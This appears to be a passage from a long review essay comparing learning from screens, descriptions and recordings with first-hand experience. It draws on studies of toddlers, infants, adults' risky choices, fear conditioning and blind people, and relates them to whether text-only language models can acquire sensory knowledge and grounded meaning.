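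*Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 122 comparisons involving children up to age six. On average, children who learned from video scored about half a standard deviation lower than children who learned face to face. If the average child in the video group were at the 50th percentile, the average child in the face-to-face group would be at the 69th (Education Week, 2020). The average difference was −0.58 standard deviations in studies of imitation and −1.00 in tasks where children had to find a hidden object.

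Accounts of the meta-analysis differ on how much age matters. Education Week says that the deficit shrank by about half after the age of three, while Heimann and colleagues say that it was about three times as large before that age as after it. Strouse and Samson warn that publication bias may have inflated the overall deficit, since studies that find no difference are harder to publish. Small studies make this bias worse, and most of these were small. langcog's dataset page, *Video deficit*, lists 3,004 participants, or about 25 per experiment.

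Heimann and colleagues' results fit the general pattern. Two-year-olds who watched a tablet with an actively supportive parent remembered more than children whose parents stayed silent during a video, but less than children who saw a live demonstration. The comparison is imperfect because the silent-parent and live-demonstration results came from a separate project, which used different toys for the live and video tasks. The toys could therefore explain some of the difference between live and video.

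The deficit also depends on how long children have to watch. In Strouse's *Toddlers' imitation of new skills from video* (2007), 24-month-olds copied a three-step sequence a day after seeing it, whether live or on video. When the researcher shortened the demonstration, children still learned from the live person but did worse with the video.

A defender of the learning reading could explain these results as a difference in learning rate. In the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example, a rate of 0.2 brought an association to 0.488 after three trials. A rate of about 0.106 would reach the same value after six. A one-year-old who needs twice as many demonstrations on a screen as in person could therefore be using the same rule for both, but learning about half as much from each screen demonstration. The defender could then still claim that the two routes share a process, but not that they have equal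 effects.

### Infants who heard Mandarin from people and from recordings

Babies can at first hear differences between speech sounds in any language, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at hearing differences that their own language does not use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether five hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American babies. From the age of nine months, the babies attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which a Mandarin speaker read to them from picture books and played with them, often making eye contact and using their names. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

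The researchers then played the babies a repeating Mandarin consonant that sometimes changed to a similar one. Babies learned to turn their heads at the change, because a correct turn made a toy animal play a drum or cymbals. The babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and the control group scored 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The scores of the babies who had heard Mandarin did not differ significantly from those of babies who had grown up hearing it in Taiwan.

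In a second experiment, babies of the same age watched or listened to professional recordings of the same speakers using the same books and toys. The speakers looked into the camera so that they seemed to be looking at the baby. These babies heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 in the live sessions, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

The babies also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, their attention averaged 3.53 with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.79 with the video and 1.48 with sound alone. Attention may explain part of the result, although the babies who watched the video learned no more than those who only listened. The groups were small, with ten babies finishing the live Mandarin sessions and tests, so the study could have missed a weak effect of the recordings.

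Kuhl said in a University of Washington press release that babies learn these sounds "only if the language is produced by a human". This is too broad, since the voices on the recordings were also human. The recordings lacked a person who was present and could react to the baby.

Babies can learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes an experiment in which babies of eight to ten months got better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another experiment it describes, one-year-olds became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms after hearing them on a CD at home. Learning a first language may depend more on other people. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes a case in which deaf parents tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English by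 television.

The Mandarin experiment also bears on premise 5, that a network responds to data much as a person responds to mediated content. Kuhl and colleagues cite computer models that learn categories of speech sounds from the speech signal alone, without social cues such as eye contact or being called by name. Nine-month-old babies apparently failed to learn from recordings that contained at least as many examples as the live sessions, so the statistical information alone was not enough for them.

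### Why toddlers learn less from screens

Images on screens lack the depth information that people get from having two eyes, and they are usually dimmer and fill less of the visual field than a real scene. The poorer image may matter for toddlers, but it does not explain why the babies failed to learn sounds from clear recordings. Guellai and colleagues also report that children between 15 and 24 months have trouble transferring an action from the real world to a screen, as well as from a screen to the real world. If the image were the only problem, children who learned from real objects should not have this trouble.

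A recorded person also cannot respond to the child. In an earlier study that Troseth and colleagues describe, two-year-olds followed directions for finding an object about three times as often when the speaker was in the room as when she was on a screen. The researchers then used a live video link. For five minutes, the woman on the screen talked to the parent about the child's life, played Simon Says with the child and told the child about a sticker under the chair. After this, the children used her directions about as well as directions from someone in the room.

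Troseth and colleagues later tested the effects of a speaker's physical presence and her responsiveness separately. They assigned 176 toddlers to a speaker who was either in the room or on video, and who either responded to the child or followed a fixed script. The speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, then looked into the bucket and said, "I see a modi!" The children had to use her gaze to work out that "modi" meant the hidden object. Children of 24 and 30 months learned the word from the responsive speaker in the room, and the older group also learned it from the unresponsive one. Neither age group learned it from video, whether or not the speaker responded to them.

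For the 30-month-olds, the speaker's physical presence mattered more than whether she responded. In the earlier study, five minutes of conversation may have taught children that this particular person on a screen was relevant to them. The word task was also difficult, and the researchers collected the data before video calls were common. Even so, it is hard to attribute the deficit to a lack of response alone. Strouse and Samson likewise found no difference in the deficit between studies using live video and those using recorded video.

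A third explanation is that toddlers learn something from a screen but cannot apply it to real objects. Zimmermann, Moser and colleagues (2015), in *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?*, tested 2- and 2.5-year-olds with a magnetic puzzle of a fish or a boat. The video played on a monitor directly behind where the puzzle board would go, so the children did not have to connect two parts of the room. Children who watched the video still copied less than those who saw a live demonstration. The video group also had to wait about 23 seconds before starting, compared with 7 seconds for the live group, which may have made the task slightly harder.

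Adding a picture of the sea behind the puzzle improved copying overall but did not remove the deficit. The deficit was smaller among children who could say what they had made. A word such as "boat" applies to the pieces both on the screen and on the board, so it may help children connect them, but children who know more words could also be better at the task for other reasons.

Young children also have trouble transferring what they learn from touchscreens, even though touchscreens respond to them. *Molecular and Neurobiological Imbalance from the Use of Technological Devices* reports that 15-month-olds can learn simple skills from an interactive app but fail to use them with real objects. Children between two and a half and three also have difficulty, while children between four and six succeed.

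Parents can help with some of these problems. The University of South Dakota's *New Research from USD School of Education Shows Children Learn Best* describes an experiment in which 88 toddlers learned words from a video call or a recording. They learned best when a parent took part. A parent can name what is on the screen, respond to the child and direct the child's attention to the right object, and the experiment does not show which of these matters most. Strouse and Samson conclude that the deficit probably has several causes.

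### How children decide whom to believe

Part of the deficit might be a reasonable response to information that seems irrelevant. Troseth and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschool children learned a toy's name when told that the toy came from a local shop and was for local children, but not when told that it came from a distant country and was special to the children there. Both groups heard the name in speech, so screens did not cause the difference.

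Children also consider how accurate a speaker has been. In 2004, Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris had three- and four-year-olds watch one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Children who could say which person had made the mistakes preferred to learn new words from the accurate one, even though both people presented the words in the same way.

Children find it harder to take a source's reliability into account when they learn about it only afterwards. Roberts, Wood and Wylie (2021), in *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, showed children two websites about environmental issues, such as whether real or artificial Christmas trees are better. A week later, some of the children heard for the first time that one site contained errors and that they should not use it to answer the test. Those aged 10 to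 12 mostly left out what they had learned from that site, but those aged 7 to 9 still used it.

The older children must have kept some usable record of which site had taught them what, although they had no reason to expect to need it. This counts against the record reading at their age, at least over one week. The younger children's failure is consistent with the record reading, but they may instead have known the source and been unable to hold back an answer they remembered.

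Keeping track of who did what is not always good for learning. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which children made a collage with an adult. The children who learned most were also the most likely to claim they had placed pieces that the adult had placed. Confusing the adult's actions with their own may have helped them see those actions as something they could do too.

### Adults can learn more from a video

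The advantage of a live teacher can reverse in adults. Martin, Underwood and Molinaro (2019), in *I'm Doing Better on My Own*, taught unfamiliar English words to Spanish university students. In each condition, the students saw pictures of twelve objects, such as a rake, and heard their names. They learned 21.1% of the words (about two and a half) from a teacher in the room, 32.8% (about four) from the same teacher on video and 23.5% when they heard only her voice.

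A second experiment gave the same pattern for invented names of unfamiliar objects. Martin and colleagues think the students did worse with the live teacher because people often find difficult tasks harder when someone is watching. The teacher kept a neutral voice and constant eye contact, which may have been more unsettling than ordinary teaching. The experiment tested only the first step in learning a word, immediately after a single presentation, but it shows that a person's presence can hinder learning as well as help it.

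Differences in longer courses seem modest. Campus Technology's *Study Finds Use of Video Boosts Learning* (2021) reports on an analysis of 105 randomised trials with 7,776 students, which compared video with lectures, tutorials or reading. Video improved results by about two points for knowledge and five for practical skills. However, most of these trials do not compare first-hand experience with second-hand content, because a live lecture is also a second-hand account of its subject. Watching a procedure on video may bring a student closer to it than hearing about it in a lecture.

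People can also perform similarly after live and televised demonstrations but process them differently. *The Role of the Human Mirror Neuron System in Supporting Communication* (Dickerson, Gerhardstein and Moser, 2017) describes a study of five- and six-year-olds who learned a card game from a live or televised demonstration. Their performance was similar, but during the televised version they showed more activity in visual areas of the brain and slightly less in an area that controls movement. Adults show a comparable pattern when they watch gestures. These measurements were taken while people watched, so they do not establish that the two kinds of demonstration left different kinds of memory.

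### Learning about risks from description and experience

People can learn about a risk by reading the probabilities or by seeing how often things happen. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give the examples of reading about a medicine's side effects and testing new software. People often choose differently depending on which way they learned, even when the underlying probabilities are the same.

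In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared choices based on written descriptions with choices based on experience. In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 32 points and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble gives slightly more on average, 3.2 points. One group read these figures. The other group saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see how many points it gave, before making one choice that counted. Of the people who read the figures, 48% chose the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled the buttons.

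People who read a description tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. People who sample tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. The simplest reason is that many of them never see the rare outcome. People in the experiment typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or roughly seven times each. The chance of missing an outcome with probability 0.1 on seven independent draws is

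$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

The possible experiences with the gamble are therefore as follows.

| Times the 32 appears in seven draws | Share of people | Average payoff they see |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48% | 0 |
| Once | 37% | 4.6 |
| Twice or more | 15% | 9.1 or more |

Nearly half of the people never see the button pay anything, so they have good reason to take the certain 3 points. The rest see the 32 more often than its true rate of 10%, because even one appearance in seven exceeds that. If the people who never see the 32 never chose the gamble, and 48% of the others chose it, as in the description group, about 25% of all the samplers would choose the gamble. The actual figure was 20%, which is close given that each percentage came from only about 25 people.

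On this estimate, small samples explain most of the gap in that problem. The two groups received different information but may have used it in much the same way. A person who presses the gamble button 50 times has only about a 0.5% chance of never seeing the 32, but few people press it that many times.

Researchers have tested whether the gap remains when sampling error is removed. In 2008, Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell gave people descriptions that matched the outcomes other people had sampled, and the gap largely disappeared. In 2009, Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart made people draw samples whose frequencies matched the true probabilities, and some of the gap remained. Wulff and colleagues analysed more than 70,000 choices and concluded that small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but that a gap persists when sampling error is almost eliminated. Its size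 depends on the type of problem. Choices between a risky option and a safe one gave the clearest sign that people weigh probabilities differently in experience and description.

The remaining gap might still not come from how people receive the information. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, distinguish how people receive information from what information they receive. A stated probability of 10% is exact, whereas one rash among ten patients leaves doubt about the rate in the next thousand. If a doctor tells a new patient that one of her ten patients had a rash, the new patient learns from a description but has the same grounds for uncertainty as the doctor.

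Many real decisions combine both kinds of learning, as when someone compares a familiar medicine with one she has only read about. *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* examined such mixed choices in two experiments. An additional experiment by the same researchers found a small gap between description and experience when both options were learned the same way. In that experiment, 48% of choices between two described options were consistent with overweighting rare outcomes, compared with 43% of choices between two sampled ones.

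The distinction may also help explain a puzzle that Schulze and Hertwig discuss in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*. Babies seem to be good at judging what is likely, while adults often make serious mistakes with probabilities. Researchers usually let babies watch events, such as balls coming out of a box, but give adults numbers and verbal problems. Adults may therefore look worse partly because their tasks are different.

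These experiments do not always favour first-hand experience. Second-hand sources often give people information about rare events that they would be very unlikely to get from their own experience. For example, someone who has taken a medicine seven times knows little about a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, but a leaflet can draw on records from many thousands of patients.

### Fear from shocks, observation and instruction

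Fear is useful for comparing direct experience with observation and description because researchers can measure a bodily reaction as well as what people say. In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of learning that a face signals a shock. One group received mild shocks with the face, a second watched another person react to shocks that came with the face, and a third was only told about the shocks. The researchers then measured tiny changes in sweating, which increases when people expect something unpleasant.

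All three groups had a stronger bodily reaction to the threatening face than to a safe one, and the reaction was about as strong in people who had only been told about the threat. Phelps and colleagues had reported in 2001 that a verbal warning about a coloured square activated the amygdala, a part of the brain important for fear, in people who never received a shock. Hearing about danger therefore engages some of the same mechanisms as experiencing it.

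The groups differed when the faces appeared too briefly to be noticed. Olsson and Phelps showed each face for a small fraction of a second and then replaced it with another face. People who had received shocks or watched someone else receive them still reacted more to the threatening face, but people who had only heard the warning did not.

A lower learning rate does not easily explain this pattern. If instruction had produced a weaker version of the same fear, the instructed group should also have reacted less to the faces they could see. It seems more likely that the warning produced a fear that depended on recognising the face. However, the absence of a measurable reaction does not prove that there was none, and researchers disagree about how to establish that someone was unaware of a picture.

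A patient known as SP, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, received shocks paired with a blue square. She could explain that the square meant a shock, and her body reacted normally to the shock itself, but it never reacted to the square. Her case shows that a person can learn from first-hand experience that something predicts a shock without developing a bodily fear reaction to it. A healthy person learns both from the same experience. Verbal instruction also provides the knowledge, which can itself cause a fear reaction, but instruction apparently does not teach everything that the shocks do.

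One experiment suggests that words can also change fears learned from experience. People learned to fear angry faces through shocks, and the fear reaction disappeared when researchers told them that no more shocks would follow and removed the electrodes. Because the researchers did both, the change can't be attributed to the words alone. Earlier experiments had found that fear of snakes and spiders is harder to remove.

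Observation complicates the distinction between first-hand experience and mediated content, because someone who watches another person get a shock sees that person's distress first-hand but does not feel the shock. In 2007, Olsson, Nearing and Phelps showed the other person on film, and viewers still learned to fear the signal without being shocked themselves. The 2004 experiment found a difference between seeing distress and hearing a warning, not between living through an event and learning about it indirectly.

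### The medium and the learner's part in events

Together, these findings are hard to reconcile with the learning reading as a general claim about people. It fails most clearly for toddlers, who often learn much less from a video than from the same demonstration in person. The fear experiment suggests that adults can also learn the same fact in ways that have different effects. A weaker version remains possible, in which people use many of the same mechanisms for both kinds of content, but to different degrees. These findings do not affect the input reading, and the record reading depends more on other research, such as studies of false memories of film.

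Some of the differences come from the medium. A flat image gives a toddler less information about depth, and a toy on a screen looks different from the toy she later has to use. These problems can lessen as children learn how pictures work or spend more time with them. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* describes many experiments in which children between 3 and 11 learned new words from videos. These results suggest that recorded content can be useful to a learner who can interpret it.

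Other differences come from what the learner does and what happens to her. When a speaker follows a baby's gaze, where the baby looks affects what she hears next. A person who stops pressing a button after seven tries has chosen how much evidence to collect, often without realising how much she might have missed. A person who receives a shock has something at stake that someone who only reads a warning about it may not. A video call, an app or a simulation might supply some of these conditions, but better pictures alone would supply none.

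Kuhl and colleagues describe young white-crowned sparrows that reject the song of another species on tape but learn it from a live bird. Blindfolded zebra finches can learn from a tutor they cannot see if the two birds can peck and groom each other. Young birds can also learn recorded songs that they play for themselves by pressing a key. This suggests that a learner can get more from a recording by having some control over it, though pressing the key may work mainly by making the birds pay attention.

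## Blind people and text-only models: what can be learned without seeing

The experiments with videos and live teachers changed how people received a lesson for a few minutes or weeks, whereas people blind from birth have lacked one kind of first-hand experience all their lives. A woman who has never seen anything knows that flamingos are pink only because somebody said so or wrote it down, and a text-only model gets all its information about flamingos that way. Studying blind people is therefore a good way to test premise 4, that mediated content can do whatever first-hand experience does. If they know as much about colour as sighted people, a critic cannot dismiss what a model has learned about colour merely because it has never seen any.

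The comparison is limited because blind people can learn the shape of an orange by touch, hear how large a room is and ask a friend what she means by "shiny". Their successes show that people can manage without sight when they have these other sources of information, but not whether language alone would be enough. We may learn more about models from blind people's failures, because a text-only model lacks these other sources, though it also reads far more than any person hears. Colour is the clearest case because no other sense detects it.

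According to Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, recordings from family homes show that blind children hear much the same language as sighted children, including words for things people can perceive only by sight.

### What blind people know about appearance

In 2019, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs included some for seeing, such as "peek", and some for light, such as "sparkle". The two groups' judgments of these visual verbs were indistinguishable. But verbs may be easy to learn from language. To peek is to look briefly and often secretly, and a person can understand brevity and secrecy without having seen anything.

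Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny got more mixed results the same year when they tested knowledge of animals. Twenty people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour, but they differed in some details even where they agreed overall. For example, blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

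Blind people know a good deal about colours themselves. Speed and colleagues cite several studies in which blind people knew that orange is more like yellow than like green. They are less likely to know which animals have which colours.

Speed and colleagues tested whether blind people know how important sight is to other people's experience of things. Seventeen Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people of similar age and education, heard 100 nouns. They rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The blind group gave sight an average of 4.09 and the sighted group 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. The blind group rated touch higher than the sighted group did, with an average of 3.35 compared with 2.74.

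Speed and colleagues asked about what "people" experience because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for sight every time. The ratings therefore measure what blind people know about sighted people's lives. Speed and colleagues describe a similar study in which deaf participants answered a question about what "you" experience and rated words lower for sound than hearing people did.

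Speed and colleagues conclude that a lack of visual experience does not affect the visual content of concepts, but their data don't fully support this. The two groups' average visual ratings were close, but their visual ratings of individual words had a correlation of only 0.55, compared with 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell. Blind participants rated perfume 2.12 for sight and sighted participants 3.47, perhaps because blind people know little about the design of the bottles. Blind participants rated satin higher than sighted participants did, at 4.25 compared with 3.12. With 17 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in the averages.

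### Knowing a colour without using it

A person can know a fact but seldom use it in their thinking. In 2007, Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill gave blind and sighted people sets of three things and asked which was the odd one out. Among fruits and vegetables, sighted people's choices partly followed colour, but blind people's did not. Most of the blind participants could name the colours correctly, and even their choices did not follow colour. With household items, whose colours vary, neither group relied on colour.

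The blind participants may have had little use for the information. A sighted shopper looks for a red tomato, while a blind shopper judges a tomato by pressing and smelling it. Premise 4 still has to account for this difference. Both shoppers know that ripe tomatoes are red, but only the sighted shopper has learned to treat tomatoes and strawberries as alike in color. If first-hand experience also teaches people which facts are worth using, a description that contains all the same facts may not replace that experience.

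Gestures can show knowledge that people rarely put into words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to act out words silently. Participants had six seconds per word and expected someone to watch later and guess the meaning. Blind participants more often failed to produce any gesture for animals and for large objects such as bridges, but the groups did not differ significantly for things people handle, such as spoons. Blind participants also outlined things in the air about a quarter as often as sighted participants did.

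Some of this difference may come from experience with gestures themselves. Sighted people have watched others trace shapes in the air, and many have drawn on paper. Blind participants drew fewer outlines even for objects they could know well by touch. To represent a spoon, they tended to form its hollow with their hands, while sighted participants mimed eating.

The same people then wrote down typical features of each thing. The two groups listed similar numbers of perceptual features overall, but the blind group listed fewer for animals. Blind participants mentioned the colours of animals and large objects less often, and the sounds of animals more often. Sighted people wrote of yellow lions and red cockscombs, whereas blind people wrote only that something was "colorful". Blind participants also mentioned the shapes of objects more often, including objects too large to hold, which makes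 it harder to explain their missing outlines by a lack of knowledge about shape.

Brain imaging suggests that blind and sighted people may store the same knowledge about colour differently. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, describe two studies in which activity in a colour area of the visual cortex reflected how similar colours are, but only in sighted people. In blind people, regions associated with abstract knowledge showed this pattern. This counts against the strongest version of the learning reading, on which seeing colours and hearing about them change a person in the same way. The evidence is indirect, because sighted people have also heard a lot about colours, and a pattern of activity in an area does not prove that the area contributes to the judgment.

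Dutriaux and Bottini tried to find out what blind people's understanding of "see" is based on. They had 25 blind and 25 sighted people memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either on a table or behind their backs. People usually remember phrases about manual actions less well with their hands behind their backs, presumably because the posture interferes with imagining the action. Since blind people explore objects by hand, the researchers expected the posture to interfere with their memory for "see" phrases too. Instead, it improved memory for those phrases, and only in the blind group. There may well be some link between the hands and the word "see" in blind people, but the theory behind the experiment predicted the opposite result.

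### Blind and deaf toddlers' first words

Adults have had decades to learn about things they cannot perceive. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied young children, using a standard questionnaire on which parents mark the words their child says. They compared 36 blind children, aged about one to nearly five, with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies, and focused on ten visual, ten auditory and ten abstract words.

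The blind children were less likely than the sighted children to say the visual words, such as "blue" and "see". The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to say auditory words such as "moo" or abstract words such as "tomorrow". Campbell and colleagues describe the sighted children as 7.08 times more likely to say the visual words, but this figure matches an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If the odds fall sevenfold, an even chance of saying "blue" becomes about one chance in eight. Some blind toddlers did say visual words before the age of two.

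The results for deaf children are harder to interpret. Twenty deaf children with cochlear implants, which give partial access to sound, were less likely than 40 hearing children to say the words studied, but the gap was not significantly wider for auditory words than for visual ones. Among 108 deaf children learning American Sign Language, signs for visual things were more common than signs such as "hear" and "radio". In the abstract, the researchers attribute such a gap to the difference between deaf and hearing children, but they compared these signers only with one another, by how early they had begun learning the language. Signs about sound might be less common than visual signs among hearing signers too.

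Together with the studies of adults, the result for blind children suggests that sight makes it easier to start using visual words, but that people without it largely catch up. Learning these words through language seems to take longer. Blind toddlers have a great deal of other first-hand experience while they catch up, which matters for the defender's argument. For example, they can learn what "look" means partly from what their mother does when they say "look at this".

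### Word statistics or inference

The studies of blind people show that they learn about appearance from language, but they could do so in several ways. They might remember what people say, such as "elephants are grey". They might learn which words tend to occur together, as language models do. Or they might reason from what they know about kinds of things, for example that a crow is a bird, so it must have feathers.

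Kim, Elli and Bedny tested the idea that blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions. If so, blind people should know most about the features sighted people find easiest to describe. The researchers found that colour was the easiest to describe, but it was also what blind and sighted people disagreed about most. They concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. Some mistakes fitted this account well. For example, knowing that a bat is a mammal helps someone infer what its skin is like but can mislead them about its shape.

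Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that word statistics could explain much of the result. As Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, recount, they used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to occur near it. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

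$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

In an invented example, "robin" occurs 8 times near "wings", 6 times near "nest" and never near "hooves". The counts for "crow" are 6, 8 and 0, and those for "horse" are 0, 0 and 10. The similarity of "robin" and "crow" is (48 + 48) / (10 × 10), or 0.96, while that of "robin" and "horse" is 0. If many texts mention a robin's feathers and few mention a crow's, the program can still treat crows as feathered, because "robin" and "crow" occur near the same words. A person would reach the same conclusion by reasoning, but the program does so without being given a rule about birds.

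The same method would do badly with colour, since it would also suggest that crows and robins are similar in colour. Reasoning from kinds would do badly too, because nearly all birds have feathers but they come in many colours. Writers also seldom state the colours of familiar things, such as the red of a strawberry. This may explain why blind people know less about animals' colours than about their skins, but it does not show which method they use, since both do badly with colour.

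Lewis and colleagues found that word statistics predicted both blind and sighted people's judgments of animals' appearance. For colour, the prediction was weaker and held only for blind people. This is some evidence that blind people rely on word statistics more than sighted people, who can remember what the animals look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that inference matters most for both people and text-only models.

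Anceresi and colleagues looked for the same reliance on language in a task that requires no judgment about appearance. They reanalysed an experiment in which early-blind and sighted Italian speakers decided as quickly as possible whether a sound was a real word. People recognise a word faster if many other words are close to it in meaning, as measured by word statistics. This effect was about one and a half times as strong in the blind group, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047, with 20 blind and 21 sighted people). The result suggests that blind people are more sensitive to patterns in language, but the task didn't test whether they use those patterns to work out facts such as that crows have feathers.

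The two sides may be closer than they seem, since statistics describe the information in language and inference is one way a learner can use it. A new word would separate them better than a familiar one. If someone says that a *dax* is a bird that hunts in the snow, a blind listener can guess from that alone that it has feathers and may be white. The simple programs in this dispute need many occurrences of a word before they can place it among other words. A modern language model can make the same guess as the listener from a single sentence in its context, even though its training consisted largely of predicting words, so a model's success is no longer clear evidence for either side.

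### How closely language models match people's sensory ratings

A text-only model lacks every sense, as the blind participants lacked sight. Researchers can test it with the kind of question Speed and colleagues used, by asking it to rate words and comparing its ratings with people's.

*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary by Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), describes a 2025 study in which Qihui Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,000 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. How closely the models' ratings matched people's depended on what the models were rating.

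| Type of rating | Examples | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | How pleasant, exciting, large or concrete a thing is | Closest |
| Sensory | How far people experience it by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or inner sensation | Weaker |
| Motor | How far people experience it through action with the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso | Weakest |

This order is what we would expect if text conveys opinions about things better than what it is like to handle them. The comparison with blind people does not extend to bodily action, where the models did worst, because blind people know it first-hand. Blind people learn about colour without seeing it, which is some reason to expect that a text-only model could too. But they learn how to hold a spoon by holding one, so their knowledge of that is no reason to think a model could learn it from text.

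The models that had learned from images matched people better on visual aspects of words, especially how concrete a thing is and how easy it is to picture. Ciaccio and Rinaldi take this as evidence that visual input adds something to language. That is plausible, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images. The study also classed concreteness and ease of picturing as non-sensorimotor ratings, so the clearest gains came in the group where the models already did best. All four models are now several generations old.

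If pictures did cause the improvement, that would be evidence against learning from text alone, but not against learning from recorded data in general, since pictures are recorded data too. Similarly, in Jackson's thought experiment, Mary, who has only seen black and white, could learn what red looks like from a colour television.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi add that nobody knows how much sensory information language contains. They cite work in which models reproduced people's associations between colours and adjectives from language alone. To separate the senses, they suggest building one model from text, another from images and a third from sounds, then finding which combination best predicts how people respond to particular words. The best combination might differ between words such as "cheese" and "democracy".

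Models may have trouble with action partly because people disagree about it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) collected ratings of 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, so that raters knew whether "table" meant furniture or a table of data. One person's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.64 with other people's for the senses, but only about 0.47 for action. GPT-4's ratings also matched people's less well for action, with correlations ranging from 0.45 to 0.75 across all the scales. It is hard for a model to give the right answer when people differ so much. GPT-4 sometimes came closer to the average rating than individual people did, which suggests that it is good at summarising many people's views.

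Trott and Bergen also tested whether people's sensory ratings contain information that language models lack. People had judged how related two uses of a word were, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The researchers predicted these judgments from the distance between the two uses in each of 12 smaller language models. For every model, the prediction improved when they added how much people's sensory and motor ratings differed between the two uses. People therefore seem to use information that the models' distances leave out, though the models might still contain it in a form that a single distance does not capture.

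A later study supports that possibility. According to Trott and Bergen, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the Lancaster norms, a collection of people's sensory and motor ratings for about 40,000 English words, and this substantially improved the models' match with people. The models may have already learned a good deal about touch and movement in pretraining, then learned from the ratings how to express it on a scale. Or the ratings may have supplied knowledge that the text had not. Either way, the models got closer to people without having a body, but they relied on ratings from people to do so.

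A better score does not show that a model has learned to use the information as people do. Connolly's blind participants could name the colours of fruits but ignored colour when comparing fruits. A similar test for a fine-tuned model would check whether its new ratings affect its answers to questions that do not ask for ratings, such as which of two tools would be harder to use with a sprained wrist.

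### The debate on grounding

Even if a model's ratings were perfect and it described tomatoes exactly as people do, there would still be a philosophical question of whether its words are about tomatoes. In 1990, Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

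On Harnad's view, people ground some words directly, by connecting them to things through their senses and actions, and can then learn other words indirectly. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told that it looks like a striped horse. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) argues that ChatGPT does not understand, because indirect grounding always depends on direct grounding and ChatGPT has none. He is surprised by how well it does anyway, and suggests that language at the scale ChatGPT learns from has regularities of its own that make up for some of the missing grounding.

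The studies of blind people fit Harnad's theory, because blind people can build on direct grounding through their other senses. The studies show that people can acquire a great deal of visual knowledge without sight, but they don't show what a learner with no direct grounding could achieve. The results from text-only models are harder to reconcile with the view that ungrounded symbols carry no information about the world, since GPT-3.5's ratings of words partly resembled people's, even for the senses. Harnad can accept this result because he thinks understanding also involves a feeling of understanding, which no comparison of ratings can detect.

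In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings who think without ever having been able to sense anything. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think. His claim is most persuasive for thoughts about numbers or logic. It is much less clear that a pure thinker could know what a lemon tastes like, but his argument does not require that. None of the experiments tests his claim, because even a person who is both deaf and blind can touch, taste and move. The weakness of text-only models on sensory and motor ratings is also compatible with his claim, since a being could think well about some things and poorly about others.

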